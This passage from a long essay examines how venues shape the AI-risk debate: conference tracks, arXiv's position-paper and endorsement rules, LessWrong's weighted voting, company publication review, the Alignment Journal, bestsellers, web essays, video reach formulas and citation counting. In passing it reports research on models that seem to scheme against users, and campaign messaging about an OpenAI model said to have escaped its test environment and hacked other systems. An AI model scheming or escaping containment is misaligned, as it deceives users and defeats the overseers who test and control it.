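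The accepted papers represent several sides of the debate. ICML's (2026) list includes one by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who argue that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve to data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and found that the period of fastest growth had already passed. Another accepted paper argues that a focus on superintelligence may leave researchers unprepared for the dangers of military AI. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) expressed more concern in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which they presented at the same conference. A year earlier, according to dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025), the organisers chose *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* for one of the track's talks.

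Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics, gave an invited talk at ICML in 2026, which did not require a paper approved by reviewers. Machine learning conferences do not exclude sceptics. It is harder to tell whether reviewers hold them to a higher standard, because a list of accepted papers doesn't show what the rejected ones argued.

### arXiv

Most machine learning papers appear first on arXiv, a free preprint server with nearly three million manuscripts. Before a submission goes online, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees check whether it is scholarly, in the right category and of interest to people in the field, but not whether its conclusions are correct. They may decline work that lacks originality or significance. They also expect a reasonably neutral tone and no stray political remarks, which would exclude many attacks on AI safety and some of the more heated defences of it.

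In October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for computer science. According to its notice *Attention Authors*, it will consider review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The staff said that they were receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce. Many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to an announcement quoted by 404 Media. The staff described the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy, since arXiv had never accepted many such papers and had made exceptions for interesting work by known researchers.

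Until January 2026, a first-time author could qualify to submit to arXiv with an email address from a reputable university or research institution. Since 21 January, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Library Learning Space (2026) reported. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Endorsers do not have to check the argument, but they must know the author or look at the paper, and should refuse anyone who seems ignorant of the field's basic facts.

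A doctoral student who needs an endorsement to post a paper can ask a supervisor, but a critic from economics or history who has never published in computer science may have to write to strangers, some of whom may do the work the paper criticises. One willing endorser is enough, so the requirement is a nuisance for most people and a serious barrier only for those with few contacts.

A study co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, found nearly 150,000 invented references in posted papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. Afterwards arXiv may accept only their peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

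arXiv's rule on position papers may burden critics more than the people they criticise, but this is an inference, since nobody seems to have counted the papers arXiv turns away by the view they defend. Researchers who run an experiment in which a model seems to scheme against its users can post their paper within days because it is a research article. A critic who thinks they misread their results often has no new data, so the reply is a position paper and must first spend months in peer review. By the time it appears, journalists and officials have read about the experiment and the models in it are out of date.

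In 2025 a group of researchers compared the study of scheming in AI with work on ape language some fifty years earlier, in which scientists read too much into their animals' behaviour. The researchers warned that a small, tight-knit set of authors might be making the same mistake with AI models, and Transformer quotes the warning at length. The critique appeared before the October rule. It was based on a close reading of other people's experiments, so a moderator might now class a paper like it as a review or position paper and ask for proof of peer review.

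The rule probably has only a modest effect on the wider debate. It also stops authors who are worried about AI from posting essays without new results, and experiments can be posted equally quickly whether their results are reassuring or alarming. Critics can sometimes turn an objection into research, as Ge and the Bastanis did when they fitted a new curve to METR's data. And if Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics of extinction risk mostly write opinion pieces and blogs, few of them were using arXiv before the rule.

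Authors can also post elsewhere. Philosophers and social scientists have their own preprint servers, and Stanford's library has invited the university's computer scientists to put position papers in the Stanford Digital Repository, where the papers get a permanent identifier at once. Independent writers cannot use Stanford's repository, but anyone can post to Zenodo, a general repository that also issues permanent identifiers. None of these sites has arXiv's readership. Authors worried about AI risk can partly make up for that by posting on LessWrong, where many alignment researchers will see their work the same day. Sceptics have no forum of their own with a similar specialist readership, so being kept off arXiv probably hurts them more.

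### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong's moderators check newcomers' submissions, and members then decide by voting how many people will see a post. The forum gives more weight to votes from members who have earned many points, and any member can cast a strong vote that counts for more than an ordinary one. The front page ranks posts by score and age, so a post that gets few early votes soon drops out of sight. Comments have a second vote for agreement, which lets a reader mark a comment as both wrong and worth reading.

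Weighted votes help experienced members keep bad posts off the front page, but they also give the forum's established opinion an advantage. For example, if 30 new readers give a sceptical post one point each and 12 long-standing members cast strong votes against it worth three points each, the post ends up at minus six, although 71% of the voters liked it. Long-standing members may well be better judges of quality, but they are also more likely than newcomers to hold the forum's usual views, for the reasons Trammell gave.

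The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller offshoot of LessWrong that is much harder to join. Transformer reports that a would-be member must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, and that the site's advice is to produce a lot of great alignment content and post it on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This keeps the discussion expert and quick, but a professor who thinks the field's basic assumptions are mistaken must impress people who hold them before joining, and few such professors will think it worth the trouble.

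Some social researchers see the forums as one part of a larger system. They studied four activities through which the AI safety community produces knowledge and recruits members: online community-building (web forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their account, these reinforce each other. A student might join a university group, read the forums, take a job at an AI company and write safety papers that other forum members then discuss. People who have followed this path now work in industry, universities and policy organisations. In such a system, an assumption could pass from one setting to the next without anyone outside testing it. But members of most academic disciplines, including economics, also train, hire and review one another, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that the ideas are wrong or that members suppress objections.

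Some well-known LessWrong posts count against the stronger charge that forum members punish dissent. Grace's counterarguments to the case for AI risk scored highly. In 2022 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, posted a long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky that became one of the highest-scoring posts in the forum's history. Krueger used the forum to tell members that some established academics thought them absurdly overconfident. These posts would not have been received so well if members simply voted down whatever they disliked.

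But Grace and Christiano were respected insiders who wrote in terms the members already used, and Christiano took the danger of AI seriously while rejecting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. Their success is good evidence that members reward disagreement about how likely catastrophe is, or how it would happen, but weaker evidence about how members treat an outsider who thinks the whole subject is misconceived.

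A LessWrong post sharing the abstract and introduction of the study of the four sites drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to follow and could not find its main point, the member who had posted it explained that it was someone else's paper, and another comment concerned formatting. No one was rude, but the comments did not engage with the study's criticism. The excerpt was dense and most posts get little attention, so this proves nothing by itself, but it suggests that being ignored is a bigger risk for an outside critic than hostile votes. Measuring either risk would require comparing the scores of sceptical and worried posts of equal quality, as judged by people both sides trust.

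### What companies allow their staff to publish

Employees of AI companies know things about the most advanced models that nobody else does, and they usually need permission to publish what they know. Permission was once fairly easy to get. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had been room for research with no commercial use. From about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, both restricted what staff could publish and post online.

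A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything that might look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Researchers learned to anticipate this, and some avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A former researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides.

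This account comes from one or two anonymous people and concerns one company, and the article includes no reply from OpenAI. But it is easy to believe, because lawyers and press officers at any large company have the same incentives. The lost projects are the hardest part to measure, because outsiders can't ask about a paper that a researcher never started, as they can about one that a company blocked.

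It is less clear which side of the AI risk debate gains. Executives at these companies often warn in public that AI could be catastrophic, and Transformer argues that they use such warnings to present themselves as the responsible people to build it. Review staff are likely to hold back more specific material, such as evidence that the company's own product behaves badly. A low bar for optimistic claims can help the worried side, since a claim that AI will soon outdo people at most work supports the first premise of the case for danger. It hurts that side when the claim is that the company has its models under control.

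Companies also withhold evidence for competitive reasons. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew partly on the company's internal data to judge how far AI was speeding up research there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Concern about a race to build dangerous systems would justify the redactions, but they could also serve a wish to stay ahead of competitors, and readers cannot tell how much each motive counted.

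METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that is right, it is strong evidence against the paper by Ge and the Bastanis, which put the fastest growth in the past. But sceptics who want to check the estimate cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR, and have to trust an organisation whose founder and several researchers used to work at AI companies. This is better than having no outside assessment, and the public knows that some of the evidence is missing. Still, the two sides are arguing from different information, and most sceptics lack access to the fuller evidence.

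### A journal for alignment research

A new publication, the Alignment Journal, is meant to combine the speed of a forum with the careful checking of a good academic journal. Its founders think that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, and that machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term performance gains. They say that only the most popular forum posts get thorough expert criticism. They hope eventually to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month.

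They plan to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper. Under one draft scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review delivered a week early, and $1,500 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the summary.

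The founders tried a simpler version at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, for about $850 a paper. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference, perhaps because their payments did not depend on it. The founders admit that paid review may look odd to other academics and that editors might favour their friends. Some government researchers could not accept the money.

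The reviewer abstract may matter more to the debate about AI risk. With each accepted paper, the Alignment Journal would publish one to three paragraphs by a reviewer on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Authors would not have to agree with the abstract, but they could withdraw the paper if they found it unacceptable. Readers of an alarming or reassuring result would then see the main objection on the same page, which rarely happens with preprints and can't be relied on with essays. At ODYSSEY, these abstracts caused very little conflict between authors and reviewers.

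The Alignment Journal welcomes some criticism of the field, including refutations of published results, counterexamples and proofs that a proposed method cannot work. It also welcomes conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and its scope includes moral philosophy and decision theory, so a paper like Thorstad's on power-seeking might qualify. Editors will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to review work on AI governance or AI's effects on society. They would probably reject Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly without sending it to a reviewer.

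The journal's stated purpose is to help design a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values, and every paper it accepts must be among the most valuable things for some alignment researchers to read. These aims are natural for a specialist journal, but a sceptic could reasonably doubt that its editors would see much value in a paper arguing that the problem will never arise. Safety-minded donors are paying for its first year. Concern about reputation also affects what the journal accepts. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied that even a slight perception of softness could hurt a new technical journal.

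The Alignment Journal also requires authors to post a preprint on a recognised server before they submit, but arXiv will not take a computer science position paper until it has passed peer review. The editors allow exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server refuses, so an author with an unreviewed position paper can still ask to submit. In September 2026 the journal had eight senior editors and was accepting papers by invitation only, but it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

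## Books, web essays, podcasts and videos: reach and persuasion

Hardly anyone outside the field reads NeurIPS position papers or articles in the Alignment Journal. Most people encounter the argument about AI risk in a book, a YouTube video or a news story about an online essay. No referee has checked these versions. Publishers, podcast hosts and channel owners decide what to carry, and they have to consider whether people will buy it or keep watching.

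### What each format does to an argument

A book has room for a complete argument. Yudkowsky and Soares had 256 pages to explain to newcomers how engineers train a neural network and argue that governments should halt the work, with further material in a large online supplement. An editor works on the prose, but publishers generally leave fact-checking to authors, so errors can reach print. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. A week later, after The New York Times made enquiries, he admitted that it contained several false or misattributed quotations that AI had invented.

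Authors also decide how much space to give opposing views. Publishers Weekly called the Yudkowsky and Soares book an urgent warning but noted that it presents very few opposing views. A reader who wants them has to look for a review, and a long one can take a while to appear. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), which assessed the book for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, appeared 80 days after the book came out.

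On the other hand, a book gives critics something definite to answer. The start-up Mechanize, which wants AI to automate ordinary work, complained in a web essay that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text to respond to, so it chose this book as the nearest thing. A LessWrong member then reposted the essay as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* and added comments within the text on what they considered errors. People who read the essay there see the objections alongside the argument, while people who buy the book don't find Mechanize's objections in it.

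A podcast interview can last three hours, and a good host can press the guest on a weak point, which a reader can't do with an author. But the host chooses the guest, and most interviews have only one. Even a planned debate can end up one-sided. In 2026 Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was due to debate the policy writer Dean Ball at Yale about whether to ban superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a travel delay kept Ball away, so the organisers turned the event into a fireside chat. Soares was one of six panellists at another debate that spring, which the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, ended by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

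A two-minute clip from a long interview usually keeps the boldest claim and loses the reasons and qualifications around it. This affects both sides of the AI risk debate, although a frightening sentence probably holds up better in a clip than an explanation of why hospitals adopt new technology slowly.

### Bestsellers by believers and by critics

A university press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the book reached 17th place on The New York Times's science bestseller list that August. Its famous readers mattered more than its rank. Elon Musk made headlines by agreeing that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended the book in a public interview. In 2015, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI, and that December he helped found OpenAI.

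Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for the general public, and their book sold better. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, reported that it ranked eighth in hardcover nonfiction and seventh in print and e-books combined. These lists reflect how a book sells relative to others in a single week, and pre-orders count towards the first week, so supporters encouraged people to pre-order. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an appeal on an effective altruism forum, recommended the book as the best explanation of the danger and listed its endorsements, including one from the economist Ben Bernanke. Pre-orders stood at about 5,000 before publication. MIRI (2026) later told its supporters in a newsletter that the book might never have made the list without their help.

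The rank therefore reflects organised enthusiasm as well as public interest, and some of the first buyers probably believed the argument already. The motivation gap also affected budgets. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned, which mattered little because the aim was to raise an alarm. It projected spending about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, a sum that a sceptical professor with an ordinary publishing contract does not have.

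Even so, books by critics of the AI industry have sold at least as well. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, an investigation of OpenAI, was an instant New York Times bestseller and won a National Book Critics Circle Award. Duran's first book, which attacks the politics of Silicon Valley billionaires, entered the newspaper's hardcover list in third place, according to *The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Bestseller!* (Duran, 2026). Duran had at first struggled to find an agent who would reply.

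| Book | Main claim | New York Times list place |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) | Superintelligent AI would be very hard to control | 17th among science books for the month |
| *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) | People oversell AI, especially tools that predict behaviour | None widely reported |
| *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025) | "AI" is a misleading label, and both hype and doom distract from present harms | None widely reported |
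| *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025) | OpenAI grew at the expense of workers and the environment | Bestseller, exact place not stated |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | 8th in hardcover nonfiction |
| *The Nerd Reich* (Duran, 2026) | Silicon Valley billionaires threaten democracy | 3rd in hardcover nonfiction |

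These rankings come from different weeks and, for Bostrom, a different list, so small differences mean little. They do show that big publishers and many readers want books hostile to AI companies. BookBrowse quotes a New Yorker reviewer who found Hao persuasive that the public should worry more about labour and the environment, but a reader could agree with everything in such a book and still think that AI might kill everyone.

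Sceptics have had much better access to book reviews than to some specialist venues. On 27 August 2025, almost three weeks before the Yudkowsky and Soares book went on sale, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in a New York Times review that also covered *The AI Con*. New Scientist's reviewer found the argument readable but fatally flawed, and Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the book failed to make a scientific case. Clara Collier, in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, thought it less coherent than the authors' earlier work. Others praised it highly. The Guardian made it book of the day, and The New Yorker put it on a list of the year's best.

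Critics' books also got mixed reviews, so the press does not seem to have protected one side. *Nature* included *AI Snake Oil* among ten essential reads of 2024, but Joshua Rothman suggested in The New Yorker that its authors were perhaps too sceptical about what the technology could achieve. A review in The Guardian praised *The AI Con* for debunking myths, while a reviewer for a legal research site complained of its snark and preferred *AI Snake Oil*.

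Evidence that politicians used the books is thinner. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but it named none of them, and politicians are often polite to visitors. In a post on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy in Congress that January, a more modest claim that readers can check.

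In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted an online forum on AI as a threat to human existence, where he quoted many experts' warnings and told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. The book had been out for seven months by then, and Sanders had every reason to notice if colleagues had taken it up. The mood changed more visibly in September, when people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". It may matter more to legislators who gives a warning and when than whether it comes as a book.

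### The sceptics' missing book

An essayist who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously looked for a work arguing that it would bring only ordinary risks that people know how to handle, but found none as deep as the best works on the other side. The essayist could recommend only three short pieces: a 2019 article by the scientists Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, Grace's counterarguments, and Krueger's list of rules of thumb that count against the case for extinction. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Grace and Krueger are closer to safety researchers playing devil's advocate than to committed opponents. The essayist was not very surprised by the lack of deeper work, because "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a book.

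At least one serious book disputes the case for AI danger, so the claim that none exists is literally false. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, argues at length, on mathematical grounds, that computers cannot match human intelligence. If this is right, the case for danger fails at its first premise, that they can. But recent progress in AI has supported that premise more strongly than any other, which has made the book less convincing.

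Each of the other candidates covers only part of the subject. Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a careful guide that argues people overestimate what AI can do, a claim that was easier to defend then than now. Narayanan and Kapoor give one of the eight chapters of *AI Snake Oil* to human-level AI, and argue there that the supposed threat would require the technology to work reliably, which they doubted. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that believers in doom and believers in paradise both mistakenly see AI as a single autonomous force. They spend more of the book on workers, surveillance and energy than on any premise about power-seeking machines.

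Becker (2025), in *More Everything Forever*, probably comes closest among recent popular books. Over 384 pages, Becker disputes the whole vision of the future that some technology billionaires promote, which includes space colonies and digital immortality as well as superintelligence, and finds no good evidence that it will come about. Becker is at least as interested in the billionaires' motives as in their reasoning.

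A narrower version of the complaint still holds. No well-known book yet assumes that AI will become extremely capable and then carefully examines the remaining premises, which are that such systems would have badly wrong goals, seek power and succeed in taking it. Thorstad does some of this in a paper. The book that Narayanan and Kapoor plan for 2027 may do more, since their argument about slow adoption no longer depends on AI being weak.

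### Essays that reached officials without peer review

Three web essays did much to shape the public debate in 2024 and 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, posted *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, arguing that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and that the American government would have to get involved. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, narrates the next few years almost month by month, and one of its endings is human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. None of the three went through journal peer review.

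JD Vance is the best-documented official reader of any of these works. In May 2025 the vice president told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read Kokotajlo's paper, although he had not listened to Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo. The public evidence that officials read *Situational Awareness* is weaker. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024, but she held no office. Essays can evidently reach powerful people quickly, but this reach, like the World Bank's copy of Narayanan's slides, is not evidence that they changed a policy.

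The press covered both sides. In a May 2025 New Yorker article, Rothman presented "AI 2027" and *AI as Normal Technology* as incompatible views of the future, so readers encountered the worried and skeptical positions together. The two groups of authors later wrote a joint article.

"AI 2027" had an advantage on video because it is a story. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a 2025 forum post, a creator of TikTok clips and YouTube interviews about AI safety described encountering the scenario in several formats. The creator first heard of it in a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, then read the essay while listening to the audio version. The creator then watched an animated film by the channel AI Species, with a timeline and dramatic music, and a film by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that used a board game to show the events. Each version made the scenario feel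 more concrete. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions take a long time to absorb a technology would be much harder to film because it has no villain or ending.

Repetition also makes reach hard to count. The creator had the impression, from talking to viewers, that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. If five channels each make a video about the same essay and each video gets 100,000 views, the 500,000 total views may come from not many more than 100,000 people.

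### Measuring the reach of podcasts and videos

View counts alone are a poor measure, since a view may last ten seconds or two hours. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a more ambitious one with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. They wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, and began with YouTube because it offers good data. Their formula is:

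Adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. Suppose a 60-minute podcast gets 100,000 views. Where a creator had supplied no data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33%. At that rate, the total is 100,000 × 60 × 0.33, or 1.98 million viewer-minutes. The creator of the TikTok clips replied that their most-viewed podcasts averaged only 12%, which would bring the total down to 0.72 million.

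The other terms are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a random member of the human population and rises for people with more influence or resources, usually to between 1 and 10. Fidelity combines how important a message is with how well the video conveys it. The average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1. Abramovitch expected normal values to run from 0.1 to 100 for audience quality and from 0.01 to 10 for fidelity. Across those ranges, the two terms together can make one minute of video count a million times as much as another.

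Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1. A video gets 1 if it conveys exactly what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear, and −1 if it conveys the opposite, which in Abramovitch's example is a call to accelerate AI as fast as possible. If a funder who fears extinction scores a sceptic's podcast at −1, and the other quality terms are 1, all 1.98 million minutes of the podcast's viewing time count as harm. More viewers or a clearer explanation would make the score worse.

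A fair debate also scores poorly. If the worried guest and the sceptic each speak for half an hour and viewers watch both equally, one half adds 0.99 million and the other subtracts 0.99 million, so the debate scores zero, the same as if nobody had watched. A sceptical funder using the same formula would reverse all the signs. Abramovitch acknowledged that this term is the most subjective and invited readers to put their own values into the spreadsheet. The formula is a reasonable tool for a donor who is already sure what the public should believe, but it cannot measure whether the public hears both sides.

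Good AI safety channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes for each dollar spent, or two and a half to five hours. Abramovitch compared this with cruder ways to buy attention:

| Way of buying attention | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, after quality adjustment | 150–300 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement, counting each viewer three times for influence | 24 |
| Paying people the average world income to watch | 10 |
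| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | 8 |

Most of the gap may come from the quality scores. Abramovitch estimated that Miles had spent about $1 million over ten years and earned 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar, which is three or four times the figure for advertising. Miles's audience received a quality score of 12, partly because several people credited the videos with starting their careers. That score alone raises the figure from 32 to about 380.

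The costs were uncertain as well. Abramovitch added up known grants to Rational Animations, a channel that makes polished cartoons, and estimated its costs at about $3.5 million, but the channel's own figure was almost $4.4 million. He also subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs, so a channel that exactly broke even would get an infinite score. He accepted that the formula somewhat broke down for the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which had about $500,000 in revenue.

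The TikTok creator found larger errors. Abramovitch had understated their viewing time by a factor of ten and put their costs at $24,000 instead of $8,000. Correcting both raised the creator's score from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch had also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast had about one million, and most of the rest came from a few films about killer drones and nuclear war. Some podcasts had also bought views through advertising. The creator suggested looking at likes, since 20,000 views with 50 likes is a sign that few of the viewers chose to watch.

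The creator had a stake in the ranking and had asked Abramovitch to delay publication. But most of these corrections concern facts that others can check, and they are big enough to change the ranking. They also tend to reduce the apparent reach of long podcasts, where guests have the most time to explain a complicated view.

In the follow-up post, the creator proposed counting actions instead of minutes. The small channel Siliconversations had made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI, and it produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI reached 1.4 million views, but the creator believed from conversations with both that it led to far fewer emails. Abramovitch had earlier told readers who objected to counting minutes that longer formats are more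 likely to lead people to act, and that reading a book, which takes perhaps 1,000 minutes, takes more effort than watching a video. He planned to give reading more weight in later work.

Counting the actions viewers take, such as sending emails, suits campaigners, but it would understate most sceptics' influence even more than counting minutes watched. Someone persuaded that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe has no obvious action to take, unless a sceptic has persuaded them to oppose a particular law.

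*The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. The film's team told MIRI that an average documentary earns less than that in its entire run. MIRI's only part in making the film was two interviews with its staff, but it asked its supporters to buy tickets and later to post reviews. MIRI still judged that the film had not reached a critical mass. A moderately successful YouTube video gets more than 80,000 views, although a cinema audience is much more likely to stay to the end.

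### What persuades people

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three big conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate them. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers. They rated a series by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk by Carlsmith about power-seeking AI lowest. In their comments, they said they disliked philosophy and speculation and asked for evidence.

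The study included essays, talks and transcripts but did not test the effect of format. The pieces differed in author, length and claims, and every participant went through them in the same order. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each piece, which is different from how far it changed their minds. The least popular introductions were also among the most direct about extinction, so a gentle text might have scored well because its claims were easier to accept.

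Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to conferences. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that they had done something new at work because of it. Those are large shares for a single conversation, perhaps because a private interview lets a doubter raise an objection and hear an answer at once. But the study had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry. Language models were also far weaker then, so researchers would bring different experience to a similar conversation today.

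Short texts can seem persuasive when the test is simple. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of people who read a three-minute article about superintelligence then described themselves as moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, but participants can usually guess which answer is expected. AI Impacts reported a more modest result in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of Americans that its organisers ran four times because the results confused them. In the large round, which included no counterarguments, arguments for danger raised people's risk estimates only slightly more often than they lowered them. This suggests that the public does not simply adopt whatever case it hears.

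Newer tests, several of them run by campaigners, mostly compare messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action, because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the idea to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. The story that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then came to catastrophe.

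Both test content, so a campaigner can use them to decide what to mention first, but not whether to put it in a book or a video. A message that wins support for regulation is also not necessarily a better argument. Campaigners do seem to be widening their message beyond extinction. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, partly in the hope that readers who came for those subjects would stay for the long-term risks. If others do the same, the public will hear less of the five-step case that academic critics such as Thorstad have tried to refute.

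The closest thing to a study of a single format is a survey taken at Harvard on 11 March 2026, at an event where Soares spoke about the book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports audience members' answers to identical questions before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. According to its abstract, 89 people completed both surveys. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk is a priority.

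The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and the question was about unrestrained AI development, which makes a high answer easier to give. The survey had no comparison group that read the same case or heard a sceptic argue the opposite. A clip from the talk later went viral on TikTok, where it presumably reached far more than 89 people, but the survey covered only those in the room.

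## What citation counts show and what they miss

A video that reaches a million people can receive far fewer scholarly citations than a paper with a few hundred readers. Funders and hiring committees use citations to judge academic work, and readers who follow references mostly find what earlier authors chose to cite. Citations are also the easiest form of influence to count, but the count depends on the database.

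### How databases count citations

A citation database collects the reference lists of a set of documents and matches each reference, where possible, to a record of the cited work. A work's citation count is the number of documents with a matching reference. Forum posts are normally not in that set, so a post that discusses a journal article adds nothing to the article's count. A forum post may still gain a citation when a journal article refers to it, provided the database keeps a record for the post.

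Web of Science, a subscription service, covers journals that its editors select, along with some conference proceedings and books. OpenAlex is free and gathers records from publishers and from repositories such as arXiv. Google Scholar crawls the web for documents that look scholarly, including theses, preprints and reports, and Google publishes no full list of what it covers. All three record many books as cited works but extract the references inside books less consistently. None routinely counts citations from web essays, LessWrong posts or podcasts. If 500 forum posts discussed Grace's counterarguments and ten indexed papers cited them, the citation count would be ten at most.

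*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024) compared 16.8 million recent publications covered by all three databases and found that OpenAlex recorded about as many references per publication as the two subscription databases. Large differences in citation totals therefore probably come from documents that only some databases index. For AI risk, these include many of the preprints and institutional reports in which much of the debate takes place.

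Citation totals for the same paper can differ widely between databases. Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper, which fraudulently linked a vaccine to autism, had 2,192 citations on Google Scholar in November 2015, according to the Australian medical news site MJA InSight+ (2015). A later study, *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, used Web of Science, a smaller database, and analysed 1,153 citing works after excluding 58. That is little more than half the Google Scholar total, even though the paper had had more time to be cited.

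Citation databases also contain errors. *uCite* merges nine public sets of biomedical citation data and filters out unreliable links. It found that one source listed 1,645 references for a single paper, 933 of them unreliable. Errors that large are rare, but they are a reason to check surprising totals by hand.

### Praise, criticism and passing mentions

A citation database counts every citation equally, whether the citing author admires the work, attacks it or mentions it in a list. Of the 1,153 works that cited Wakefield's paper, 72.7% cited it negatively and only 94 (8.2%) affirmed it. Wakefield was an author of 15 of those 94.

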